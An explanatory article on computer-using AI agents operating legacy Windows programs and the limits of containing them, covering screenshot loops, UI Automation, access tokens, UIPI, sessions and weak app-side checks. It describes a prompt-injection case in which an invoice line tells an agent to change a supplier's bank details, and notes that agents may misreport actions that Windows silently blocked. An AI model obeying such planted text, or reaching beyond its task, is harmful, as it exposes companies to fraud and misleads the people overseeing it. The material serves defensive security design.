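# Computer-using agents and legacy Windows applications: limiting what the agent can reach

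## Computer-using agents and Windows programs without an API

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and sending mouse and keyboard input. Organisations have begun to use these agents to operate older Windows programs that other software cannot readily control, such as accounts packages and systems for patient records and insurance claims. The agent needs a desktop to work on, and whoever sets it up has to decide how much that desktop contains. Often the desktop contains everything an employee could open.

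### Why the old programs stay

An application programming interface, or API, is a defined set of commands that one program can use to call another. A modern accounting package might have a command that creates an invoice. Another program sends the supplier, the date and the amount, and receives a confirmation or an error. A legacy application is an older program still in use, and here the term means a Windows program without a usable API. Such a program can be operated only through the windows, menus, fields and buttons its makers built for people. Some of these programs do all their work on the PC. Others give the user access to a mainframe, a type of large central computer that many banks and insurers use to process transactions.

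The owners have reasons for leaving such programs alone. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026), a product notice from Amazon's cloud-computing company, lists years of customisation, undocumented logic and strict compliance requirements. Undocumented logic is probably the hardest to overcome. If a program's rules exist only in its code, programmers have to work them out before they can specify a replacement or add an API.

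Nobody has shown well how common the problem is. The usual figures come from AWS's *Modernize your workflows*, the blog post that introduced the same product. It cites a 2024 report by Gartner, a market-research firm, without giving the report's title. According to AWS, the report found that 75% of organisations run legacy applications that lack modern APIs, and that 71% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) run critical processes on mainframes "without adequate programmatic access". InfoQ's *AWS WorkSpaces Now Lets AI Agents Operate Legacy Desktop Applications Without APIs* repeats both figures in almost the same words, also without a title.

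The 71% figure was in use before 2024. ASPG (2021), a vendor of mainframe tools, listed it as the share of Fortune 500 companies that use mainframes. Mullins Consulting's *The Mainframe is Alive and Well* attributes the same statistic to resources cited by IBM, which makes mainframes. Neither page mentions a lack of programmatic access. Gartner may have measured something new in 2024 and arrived at the same number, but it seems likelier that the qualifier about access was added to an old statistic about mainframe use. If so, 71% is an upper limit on the share of companies without programmatic access, since some companies that use mainframes have it.

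The 75% figure has no such trail. Even if it is right, it would count an organisation with one forgotten program the same as one that runs its whole business on such programs. AWS benefits from both figures because it rents out the desktops the agents would work on. IBM and ASPG used the older version as proof that mainframes still matter. It is plausible that many organisations depend on programs without APIs, but these percentages add little evidence for it.

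### One cycle of the agent

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic design: the agent perceives the desktop, typically through screenshots, and acts by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. AWS demonstrated this on a sample pharmacy program with no API, where an agent looked up a patient, searched for the medication, placed the order and confirmed the refill. In a program of that kind, the start of the job would go roughly like this:

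1. The agent's software captures the desktop as an image. AWS used 1280 by 720 pixels.
2. The software sends the image to the AI model, together with the task and a record of the steps so far.
3. The model returns an action, for example a left click at the position where the image shows the patient search field.
4. The software passes the click to Windows, and the pharmacy program responds as it would to a person's mouse.
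5. The software captures a new image. If the cursor now stands in the search field, the model's next action is to type the patient's name.

The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as complete or the software reaches a limit on steps. The pharmacy program doesn't have to change. But in this basic form the model gets information about the program's state only from the screenshot, so a record that loads just after the screenshot is taken, or a warning hidden behind another window, can't affect its next action.

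Working from screenshots is slower and more expensive than calling an API. Reflex, an AI coding company, compared the two methods on the same task. InfoQ reports that the screen agent used roughly 500,000 input tokens (the chunks of text or image data that a model reads) and took 17 minutes, while the API agent used 12,000 tokens and took 20 seconds. Palash Awasthi of Reflex argues that better models will make fewer mistakes per screenshot but will still need as many screenshots to reach the data. He is probably right about the number of steps, but the price of each step has fallen. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for desktop work released in October 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). At that rate, the screen agent's input in Reflex's test would cost about 50 cents, far less than replacing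 an old program.

### How this differs from scripted automation

Companies automated on-screen tasks long before computer-using agents existed, through robotic process automation (RPA), which is scripted software that repeats fixed steps in a user interface. For each step, a developer gives the script a selector, a stored description that identifies a particular button or field. When a software update renames a field or moves it to another form, the selector may match nothing and the script stops. Microsoft, which sells both kinds of automation, gives the example of an RPA script that broke each time a web form changed. It advises customers to keep RPA where the interface is stable and to use an agent where layouts shift or the decisions are more complex.

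RPA scripts and computer-using agents differ in security as well as maintenance. A developer can read every step of an RPA script before it runs. Even under an account with wide access, the script will ordinarily touch only what its steps name. A computer-using agent chooses each step as it works, so it can handle an unfamiliar dialog box, but nobody can list its actions beforehand. The harm it can do is therefore limited by what its account can access.

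### From research tool to Windows product

In April 2024 the research group XLANG Lab published OSWorld, a set of computer tasks for testing agents. The paper *OSWorld* reports that people could complete over 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12.24%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released computer use to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in early 2025. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the benchmark influenced testing at both companies, among others.

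Microsoft announced a preview of computer use for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little programming, on 15 April 2025. Visual Studio Magazine's *You Can Now Apply for Early-Stage AI Agent 'Computer Use'* quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna on its scope: "If a person can use the app, the agent can too." He meant this as a promise about compatibility, but it equally describes the problem of limiting what the agent can reach.

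Products for everyday Windows work arrived in 2026. Anthropic released desktop control for Claude as a research preview, on macOS in March and on Windows on 3 April. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), Claude first tries connected applications such as Slack and takes over the screen only when no other interface is available. With a legacy application, Claude will normally have to use the screen. AWS opened its desktops to agents in a preview on 5 May and made the service generally available on 30 June. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)* (2026) presented the preview as a way for agents to use programs without modern APIs.

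Microsoft's counterpart, Windows 365 for Agents, also became generally available in 2026. It supplies Cloud PCs, which are Windows machines that run in a data centre and are operated by the agent over the network. In November, Microsoft added a preview that lets agents on those machines reach applications on a company's own premises, using agent identities, accounts that belong to the agent and not to a person (*Windows 365 at Ignite 2026*, 2026). OpenAI also promoted GPT-6 Astra's ability to use a person's computer when it released the model in September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

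### What current agents can complete

Published scores can look contradictory because they count different things. The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes at the median, and each task passes or fails as a whole. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on a revised version of that test. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a person about 1.6 hours at the median and have about 27 checkpoints each on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that full completion requires every checkpoint to pass, while the partial score is the average share that pass. An agent that fills in a claim correctly but doesn't submit it could earn most of the partial score but no credit for completion.

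AI companies tend to advertise the partial score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, OpenAI claims the leading position in computer use based on a partial OSWorld 2.0 score. Steel.dev, which runs a public leaderboard, labels each score as full or partial and warns that releases of the test differ.

| Test | System | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (short tasks) | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – | Yutori |
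| OSWorld 2.0 (long tasks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.0, with simulated delays | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |

Leaderboards differ on the highest rate of full completion for the long tasks. Steel.dev lists 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, while Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists 44.33% on its *Computer Use* leaderboard. On either figure, the leading agent leaves more than half of the long tasks at least partly unfinished. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

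Newer results do not settle the matter. NewsBricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* gives a result for OSWorld 2.1, where Terra reached 53.8% with its reasoning effort set to low, but does not say whether that figure includes partial credit. In November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relayed OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam. That test at least has agents operate real software in Windows as well as Linux sandboxes, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

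Even short tasks look less complete when judges check the steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used AI judges to rate more than 2,800 subgoals across about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the failures included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal. On the long tasks, XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents handled individual controls well but dropped constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification.

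None of these tests measures work in an old Windows claims system. OSWorld 2.0 mostly uses current desktop software and websites built for the test, although one task involves a legacy reimbursement portal. A firm with an unusual program will have to run its own trial.

### A narrow task and a whole desktop

OpenAI's example of high-volume work for GPT-6.1 Terra is reading incoming invoices and entering the details into accounting software. An accounts clerk might hand this job to an agent.

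The clerk signs in to Windows with a user account, which determines what Windows and many programs let the clerk do. A permission is a rule that lets an account do a particular thing, such as read a folder, start a program or approve a payment. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. For the invoice job, that means access to the folder where invoices arrive and the form for entering them, but not to the clerk's email or the payroll files. One way to apply this rule is with an allow list, which names the permitted applications, sites or actions so that the system can refuse all others.

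Least privilege would be sensible even if agents only made honest mistakes, but prompt injection makes it more pressing. In prompt injection, an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, anyone who can send the company an invoice can include a line telling the reader to change a supplier's bank details on file. A clerk would find that odd, but a model receives the line in the same screenshot as the amount due and may follow it. Help Net Security reports that, according to OpenAI, Terra held up well against such malicious instructions in OpenAI's own tests. That result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and the damage a misled agent can do still depends on what it can reach.

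An agent on the clerk's desktop can usually reach a good deal, which may include email, shared folders, a browser already signed in to the bank, and every menu of the accounting program that the clerk's role opens. AWS presents it as an advantage that agents can run under existing Active Directory identities (the accounts that many companies manage centrally for Windows), with the access policies that apply to employees. Those policies bring order and an audit trail, but they also give the agent an employee's broad access, which the company granted on the understanding that a person who could be fired for misusing it would use some judgement. The Decoder raised the same worry about Claude's desktop control, citing privacy, error rates and a larger attack surface (more places where an attacker can get in).

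Five views on how to narrow that access have support among vendors or researchers:

- The agent works in the user's own session, the Windows environment that opens when that person signs in, and the user approves each application before the agent may operate it.
- The agent gets an account, session or machine of its own, which keeps its access and its actions separate from any person's.
- The agent receives the window of one application, delivered from a remote machine, with no desktop around it.
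- Each action in a task needs its own permission, so that an agent may enter an invoice but not approve its payment.
- The owner builds a defined set of commands in front of the old program, and the agent calls those commands instead of operating the screen.

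## How software sees and operates a Windows application

Each of the five views needs an enforcement point, the component that refuses a forbidden action. This could be the model, the agent's software, Windows or the application. Windows is an attractive choice because it sits between the agent and every program on the machine, and text the agent reads, such as a line on an invoice, can't change its rules. But Windows can enforce rules only on what it checks, which depends partly on how the agent's software sees and operates a program. The four main methods are screenshots with synthetic input, UI Automation, window messages and a remote desktop stream.

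### Screenshots and synthetic input

In the basic cycle of screenshot and click, the model receives an image that shows what a person would see, including custom-drawn charts and tables. It doesn't get a list of controls, so it has to infer from the picture that a grey rectangle is a button.

The agent's software acts by generating synthetic input, meaning mouse and keyboard events that come from a program instead of a device. It usually does this with the Windows function SendInput, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, inserts events into the keyboard or mouse input stream. A synthetic click reaches an old program in much the same way as a physical one, so the program needs no changes to respond.

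These events don't specify a target window, so Windows delivers a click to whatever window is at that point on the screen, and keystrokes to whatever window is active. If an email notification covers the Save button just before the click, the agent opens the email. The agent shares the input stream with the person at the desk, so they can also interrupt each other.

Capturing a usable image of a Windows application can be difficult. *Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) describes the problems that Bonacci's company, Cua, met while building a driver, the component that carries out an agent's clicks and keystrokes. One Windows function captures many older programs well but returns a black image for some newer ones. A newer function reads the finished image of a single window even when another window covers it. Copying part of the screen captures whatever is on top, which may be the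 wrong program. A minimised window has no image to capture.

Capturing one window instead of the whole screen keeps the clerk's email out of the model's input. This is worth doing, but it depends on the agent's software, which could capture the full desktop at any time.

### UI Automation

UI Automation is the Windows accessibility interface that lists a program's controls and lets other software operate them. Screen readers and similar aids use it, and so do scripts that test software. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* describes a tree of elements with the desktop at its root. Application windows come directly below the root, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview*, and below each window are its menus, buttons, toolbars and lists.

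Every element has properties, such as a name and a control type, and control patterns, which are sets of operations that suit its behaviour. Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview* gives the examples of Invoke for a button and Scroll for a list. An agent that uses this route can receive "button, Save" as text instead of having to recognise the button in an image. Because the tree starts at the desktop, the agent's software can also find the payroll window and the browser.

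The accessibility tree is least reliable for custom-drawn controls. If an accounting program paints its own grid of invoices, the tree may contain one blank area where a person sees forty rows. Microsoft offers an interface for making such controls visible, but the program's developer has to write the code, and the developer of an old program may have gone out of business. Windows supplies built-in support for its standard controls, so a plain program from the 1990s can work better here than a newer one with a custom design.

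Even when a program provides a tree, the tree may be unreliable. Bonacci reports accessibility code that hangs, gives wrong information or omits controls visible on the screen. For some programs, his driver falls back on Microsoft Active Accessibility, the predecessor of UI Automation, because the older interface still distinguishes the two halves of a button with a drop-down arrow.

### One press of the Save button

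Suppose the clerk's agent has filled in an invoice and now has to save it.

When the agent works from screenshots, the model returns a position, say 900 pixels across and 610 down. The agent's software converts this to the screen's real resolution and calls SendInput to move the pointer, press the left button and release it. Windows finds the window at that point and puts the mouse events in the queue of the program that owns the window. The accounting program takes them from the queue, treats them as a click on Save and runs the code that stores the invoice.

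With UI Automation, the agent's software searches within the accounting window for a button named "Save". It then calls the button's Invoke pattern, which Microsoft's *UI Automation Specification* defines as the equivalent of a click. CODE Magazine's *What's New in Windows 7 Automation API* shows how to write such a call. UI Automation passes the request to the code that represents the button, and the accounting program stores the invoice. Because the call doesn't use coordinates, the software doesn't need to move the pointer, and the call works even if a notification covers the button.

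Agent software can combine UI Automation with lower-level input. When Bonacci's driver receives a model's request to click at a position, it first uses UI Automation to identify the control there. The driver calls Invoke if the control supports it, and generates lower-level input only when that fails, for instance on a drawing surface. A rule that blocked only SendInput would therefore miss many of the agent's clicks.

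### Window messages

Windows programs receive much of their input as messages addressed to a window. Each window has a handle, a number that identifies it, and in older programs each standard button or text field often has one too. Other software can look up a handle and use it to send messages directly. With these messages it can read a control's text, replace that text, or simulate a mouse click at a given position.

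An agent that works this way can read titles and field contents but gets no picture. It can operate a program in the background while the user works in another window. Custom-drawn controls are also a problem, because a painted grid usually has one handle for the whole grid and none for its cells. Some programs also ignore messages that don't come from the real input stream. Bonacci found this with clicks on content drawn by Chromium, the browser engine that many desktop applications contain. His driver then reports an error, and the caller must decide whether to bring the program to the front and use synthetic input.

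### A program inside a remote stream

Citrix software and Microsoft's Remote Desktop can run a program on one machine and send its picture to another. If a claims system is delivered this way, a local program called a client displays it on the clerk's PC as an image inside the client's window. UI Automation on the PC can list the client's own frame and toolbar, but normally not the buttons in the image. Window messages also reach the client and not the claims system. The agent therefore has to use screenshots and synthetic input. Compression can blur small text in the image, and delay can make the agent click where something used to be.

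If the agent's software runs on the remote machine instead, it can also use the other routes. Either way, Windows on the remote machine controls access to the claims system, based on the account signed in there. The clerk's PC can block the whole client window but can't apply a rule to one button inside it.

### The access token

Windows decides most of what a program may do by checking its access token, an internal record of whose authority the program runs with. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* explains that Windows creates the token at sign-in and fills it with the user's identity, group memberships and special privileges. Programs that run under the same account normally get the same token. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's permissions.

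If the clerk starts the agent's software, it runs with the clerk's token, so it can open the invoice folder and any payroll folder the clerk can open. Any programs the agent starts inherit the same access. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* makes this point about PowerShell and Python, which can run whatever commands an agent writes. Windows allows this access because the token identifies the clerk's account, not the model that generated the action.

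Microsoft is adding a way to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. Its *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that Windows can tag the processes and tokens of an agent that works in the user's session. This will help an investigator find out whether the user or the agent deleted a file. A tag used only for attribution does not reduce the agent's access.

Windows also checks file permissions against the program that opens the file. When the agent clicks Open in the accounting program, Windows checks the accounting program's access token, not the agent's. If a company bars the agent's own software from the payroll folder, the agent might still read payroll files by opening them in another application that has access.

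### Integrity levels and the shatter attack

For years Windows had almost no checks on what programs on the same desktop could do to each other's windows. In 2002 a security researcher published what became known as the shatter attack. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding software flaws, describes the general problem. If a program with high privileges showed a window on the user's desktop, a program with few privileges could send messages to that window and might gain the same privileges. Developers usually responded by removing windows from privileged programs.

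Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, introduced a more general solution. Each process has an integrity level, a trust rank stored in its access token. Most applications run at medium. Programs with administrator rights run at high, and Windows services run at system. A few programs that handle risky material, such as browsers displaying unknown websites, run at low.

User Interface Privilege Isolation, or UIPI, applies these ranks to windows. A process can't send most messages to a window that belongs to a higher-ranked process, or install a hook (code that intercepts another program's events) in that process. SendInput also reaches only programs of equal or lower rank. Microsoft's *ChangeWindowMessageFilter function (winuser.h)* describes how a program can make exceptions for particular messages.

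Agents can misread what happens when UIPI blocks them. Microsoft says that the message functions return success even though Windows has discarded the message. SendInput does fail, but the error doesn't show that UIPI was the cause. An agent that relied on these results might record that it had pressed a button in a program running as administrator when nothing had happened, so it has to check the screen.

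UIPI restricts what a program can control more than what it can read. A program can still send a higher-ranked window some messages that only read text, and programs of all ranks share the clipboard and the desktop's screen surface. A screenshot can therefore show the contents of a window that the agent can't click.

Between programs of the same rank, UIPI changes nothing. Microsoft's design document says that applications at medium face no restrictions on how they interact with other medium applications. It dates from the Vista era, but Google Project Zero's account from 2026 describes the same arrangement. On the clerk's desktop, the agent's software can normally do all of this to the payroll program:

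- capture its window and read its text
- operate its controls through UI Automation, window messages or synthetic input
- read anything the clerk copies from it to the clipboard
- install a hook that loads new code into it.

The last item is far more than a bookkeeping agent needs. It matters if the agent can also write and run code, because that code can interfere with the payroll program without using its buttons.

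### The uiAccess exception and elevation prompts

UIPI kept assistive software at medium integrity, such as a screen reader, from operating programs running as administrator, so Microsoft added an exception called uiAccess. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a program with this status can send synthetic input to any application window and monitor input at every integrity level.

The program must request uiAccess in its manifest, a file of declarations that comes with it. It must also have a valid digital signature from a publisher the machine trusts and, by default, be in a folder that only administrators can change. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) justifies these requirements: "The more valuable the target, the more substantial the security measures."

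Google Project Zero found nine ways around Administrator Protection, a recent Windows feature meant to separate a user's ordinary programs from administrative ones, and traced five of them to the way Windows implemented the uiAccess exception. Microsoft has fixed all nine. An agent that enters invoices does not need uiAccess, and a vendor who asks for it should have to explain why.

Elevation prompts, the dialogs in which Windows asks whether a program may run as administrator, have a further layer of protection. By default, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on the secure desktop, a separate desktop reserved for trusted Windows processes. Software on the clerk's ordinary desktop can't capture or click the prompt, so an agent there can't approve its own request for administrator rights. Some administrators turn off the secure desktop to make remote support easier.

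This protection applies only when the agent's software runs on the same machine as the prompt. An agent that operates a PC through Remote Desktop can see and answer elevation prompts, just as a person connected that way can, because the remote PC treats its clicks as coming from the signed-in user's mouse. It is safer for such an agent to use an account without administrator rights, where the prompt requires a password the agent doesn't have.

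### Sessions

An agent that signs in separately gets its own session. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says this session has an interactive desktop, clipboard, interface and input devices separate from the user's. Microsoft also documents that a process in one session can't use a window handle from another. The agent therefore can't find a payroll window unless somebody opens payroll in its session.

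Agent developers run into this separation by accident. Windows services run in Session 0, which has no interactive desktop, and agent software started from a service can end up there too. Bonacci reports that the software's screenshots and window lists then come back empty or useless. His solution is a helper program in the user's session that receives commands from the agent's software and carries them out there. Windows allows this because someone with access to the session installed the helper. An administrator who relies on separate sessions needs to know whether such a helper is present.

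Where Windows lets one account sign in twice, both sessions have the same access to that account's documents. For this reason, products that run agents in their own sessions usually give them a separate account as well.

### What macOS asks first

macOS requires the user's permission before a program can see or operate other applications. OpenAI tells users of Codex, its coding agent, to grant Screen Recording permission so that Codex can see the target application, and Accessibility permission so that it can click, type and navigate. Windows doesn't require such permission before an ordinary desktop program sends clicks to another program running at the same privilege level.

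The macOS permissions would stop an unknown program from quietly taking over the desktop, but they don't confine an approved agent to one application. OpenAI says they are separate from the approvals in Codex, which determine the applications Codex may use. So if a user lets Codex operate a spreadsheet but not the mail program, Codex's own software enforces that choice. A Windows agent that asks for approval of each application depends on the same kind of check.

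OpenAI also prevents Codex from automating terminal applications, where a user types commands to the operating system, because this could bypass its security policies. A list of approved applications restricts the agent very little if one of them can run any command.

### Which lines Microsoft defends

Microsoft is more committed to maintaining some of these separations than others. It publishes criteria for deciding which reported Windows flaws it will fix with a security update, and last revised them in May 2026. A flaw normally qualifies if it is severe enough and breaks either a security boundary or a security feature that Microsoft has committed to maintain. A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust.

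| Separation | What it should prevent | Does Microsoft intend to issue security updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Between users | One user reaching another's code or data without authorisation | Yes |
| Between sessions | One sign-in session reaching or tampering with another without authorisation | Yes |
| Between virtual machines | One virtual machine reaching another's code or data | Yes |
| AppContainer, a Windows sandbox | A program reaching outside the sandbox beyond its stated capabilities | Yes |
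| Between processes | An unauthorised process reaching or tampering with another | Yes |
| User Account Control, which shows elevation prompts | System-wide changes without an administrator's consent | Not by default |
| UIPI | Not listed | Not by default |

Microsoft says that a component is not a boundary unless the document names it as one, and the document does not name UIPI. Microsoft may still fix a flaw in UIPI, as it has done with uiAccess, but customers shouldn't count on it.

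The process boundary covers only unauthorised access, so it doesn't protect payroll from an agent that has authority to reach it. Two programs that the clerk starts at the same rank generally have that authority over each other. An agent that clicks in the payroll window hasn't broken any boundary in the table. Windows is working as designed, so Microsoft would have nothing to fix.

### Confining the agent to one program

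The company can't use Windows integrity levels to let the agent operate the accounting program and nothing else on the clerk's desktop. Lowering the agent's level would cut it off from the accounting program along with everything else. Raising the payroll program's level would block the agent's clicks, but the program would then run with administrator rights, which isn't worth the risk for a program full of bank details.

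Running payroll under a different account on the same desktop doesn't isolate it well from the agent either. Microsoft says that UI Automation doesn't connect processes that different users start through the Run as command, so the agent couldn't reach payroll through UI Automation. But it could still send payroll synthetic input, because Windows restricts SendInput by integrity level, not by user account. Google Project Zero similarly says that one high-integrity program can take over another on a shared desktop, even when they belong to different users.

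An older Windows mechanism, the job, comes closer. A job is a group of processes that Windows manages together. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)* describes settings that stop the processes in a job from using the clipboard or the window handles of programs outside it. A separate function can give the job access to one of those handles. A developer could put the agent's software in a job and grant it only the accounting window.

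This would restrict window messages, but the listed settings don't mention SendInput or screen capture, neither of which requires a target window to be specified. The permission also applies to one handle at a time, so if saving an invoice opened a confirmation dialog, a trusted program would have to notice the new window and grant access to it. A developer might make this work for a single application after careful testing, but Microsoft doesn't document it as a way to confine a computer-using agent.

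AppContainer has a firmer boundary but is suited to restricting the files and network connections available to code that an agent writes. A program inside it runs at low integrity, so UIPI prevents it from clicking in ordinary applications. If a helper outside the sandbox does the clicking, the sandbox's file rules don't apply to the accounting program, because that program still opens files with its own token.

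Microsoft Execution Containers, Microsoft's newer tools for containing agents, reflect the same division. IlSoftware.it reports that they became generally available on 7 October 2026, with AppContainer for tools that don't need a desktop, and a separate account and session for agents that work with a graphical interface. An early version, published in June, offered controls over the clipboard, display and graphical interface, but Microsoft warned at the time against treating any of its profiles as a security boundary.

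Windows can therefore reliably limit the agent to one application if the company gives the agent a separate account and session, or a separate machine, with only the accounting program available there. On the clerk's own desktop, that limit depends mainly on the agent's software.

Even in a session that runs only an accounting program, Windows has no rule that distinguishes a click on "Save" from a click on "Approve payment". It delivers both clicks to the same window, and the program determines what they do.

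## What an application built for a human operator leaves unprotected

Windows treats a click on "Save" and a click on "Approve payment" alike, so an accounting program has to block any action the agent should not take. Many older programs block less than their screens suggest. Their developers expected a person at the keyboard who could press only the buttons on display, knew the job, would stop at a warning and could be held responsible for mistakes. Where they relied on that person, the program may have no check of its own.

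### Rules that exist only on the screen

Business programs often divide their work between a client, which runs on the user's PC and draws the windows, and a server, which holds the data, usually in a database. In the litigation over Horizon, the accounting system in British Post Office branches, the judge explained that such a database rejects any change that would break its rules about the data, such as an invoice for a customer who has no record (Fraser, 2019, *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). These rules keep the records consistent, but they don't determine whether a clerk may approve a payment.

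A developer can enforce that rule in the client, by greying out the Approve button for clerks, or in the server, by refusing any approval that comes from a clerk's account. Both versions look the same to the clerk. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that leave such checks to the client. In one of its examples, the client checks the user's password, and the server then accepts a change of address without checking who sent it. MITRE recommends repeating every client-side check on the server. It still considers the client's checks useful because they give users quick feedback and can help expose an attack, since a request that the client should have stopped is probably a sign that something is wrong.

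In *Hidden GEMs*, Mulliner, Robertson and Kirda (2014) looked for this weakness in Windows business software. Developers can make a button or field hidden, disabled or read-only, which is a sensible way to guide people through a form. The researchers suspected that some developers also relied on these settings to keep less privileged users from certain functions. They built a tool to find and confirm such cases and ran it on three complex applications for small businesses and larger companies. It found many previously unreported access control flaws, and one developer had confirmed the problem by the time of publication.

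Three programs are too few to show how common the flaw is. The study's age matters less for legacy software, since a program nobody has revised since 2014 still has whatever flaws it had then. The weakness also occurs in industrial equipment. OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that MITRE cites, reported 56 vulnerabilities in products from 10 vendors whose equipment often runs power and water systems. Several of the vendors had left authentication to the client.

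An agent that works only from screenshots and clicks is limited much as the clerk is, because clicking a greyed-out button does nothing for either of them. But agent software may also be able to send window messages or run code, and a rule enforced only on the screen may not stop those. A company can't tell by looking at the program whether a rule is enforced anywhere else, so it has to ask the vendor or pay for a security test. Even then, it may decide not to fix the program. Fraser quotes an expert witness who said that large banks' systems have parts which "nobody dares touch".

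### Access sized for a person

A role in a business program usually grants the permissions for a whole job. A clerk might enter invoices, correct suppliers' addresses and run reports at the end of the month. Using one role for all these tasks saves the administrator from changing permissions every day, and the employer relies on training and supervision to keep the clerk to the task at hand.

An agent typically has one task at a time, so a role designed for a human operator gives it far more access than it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions,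 which nobody could have specified before the request. Older programs seldom let an administrator narrow a role for the few minutes a task takes.

Shared logins widen the access further. The staff of a warehouse or hospital ward may all use one login because signing in and out takes time, and an agent that runs under it gets all the access that anyone on the team needs. Programs may also stay signed in all day, so an agent can use them without a password. Leaving them open is a tolerable risk in a small office, where colleagues would notice a stranger at the keyboard, but nobody would notice an agent using the same programs.

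Regulators recognised both problems long before agents existed. The security rule under HIPAA, the American law on health records, requires a unique identifier for each user and lists automatic logoff among its safeguards.

### Warnings, and mistakes that nobody can undo

Many old programs leave the last check before a serious action to a confirmation box, such as "Post this batch? Yes/No". The box helps if the person reads it and compares it with what they meant to do. People who see the same box fifty times a day often stop reading it, but they can still stop and think when something looks wrong. With an agent, the same model chooses to post the batch and answers the box. If it misunderstood the task, it will probably click Yes for the same reason it clicked Post.

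Some agent products, such as Microsoft's tool in Copilot Studio, can pause and send a question to a human reviewer, for instance when a required value is missing. Microsoft warns customers not to treat this feature as a fail-safe. The model's behaviour triggers the question, so it may not come when a person would want it, and the feature doesn't enforce the customer's rules.

Timing weakens confirmation boxes too. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its next action on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. A person normally watches the screen while moving the mouse, but an agent that chose its click six seconds ago may press a button in a dialog that wasn't there when it looked. Xu proposes that the agent's software compare the screen with the earlier image just before each click, which takes less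 than a tenth of a second. That would catch a dialog that had just appeared, but it wouldn't help if the agent had seen the right dialog and misjudged it.

A wrong answer matters most when nobody can reverse the result. An accounting program may let a clerk delete a draft, but it can't recall a payment after the money has left the bank. In August 2020, Citigroup meant to send the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, the interest on a loan, but it sent them the full repayment of $893 million. Finextra reports that the bank was midway through replacing obsolete software from the 1990s and that it attributed the transfer to a clerical error.

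Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 a court ruled that they didn't have to give it back. An appeals court vacated that decision in September 2022 (Cadwalader, *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, 2022), and Citi settled with all ten remaining lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*). Citi took 28 months to end the dispute even though, unlike most companies that have paid a fraudster, it knew who had its money.

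### Logs that record only a user name

When something goes wrong, investigators check the program's log. In an older program, an entry may contain little more than the time, the record and a user name. This is enough as long as each user name belongs to one person and no software acts under it.

Horizon shows what can happen otherwise. The Post Office introduced it from late 1999, and it came to handle about 6 million transactions a day. Many subpostmasters, who ran the branches, reported transactions that seemed to have happened while the branch was closed. A document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) acknowledges that some automatic error corrections reversed a transaction and recorded the reversal under the original user's ID, which attributed the system's action to a person. The consequences for that person could be serious, because the Post Office could suspend subpostmasters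 over what its auditors found in the branch accounts.

If an agent uses a clerk's login for an old accounting program, the program's log shows the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent changed a supplier's bank details. Microsoft's tags for agent processes don't appear in this log because the program has no field for them. Giving the agent its own identity would distinguish the two in the log, if the program allows the company to add another user.

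### When the operator is software

Older programs rarely limit how many records a user can change in an hour, because a person's typing speed already did that. Agents aren't especially fast at each step, but they can work through the night, and several can run at once. At two minutes an invoice, one agent could enter 240 in eight hours. An agent that puts the tax in the wrong box could repeat the mistake in all 240, whereas a clerk might notice by the third. Microsoft says its Copilot Studio tool sometimes gets stuck in a loop when it encounters an unexpected screen. If the accounting program accepts the same invoice twice, a loop could fill the accounts with duplicates.

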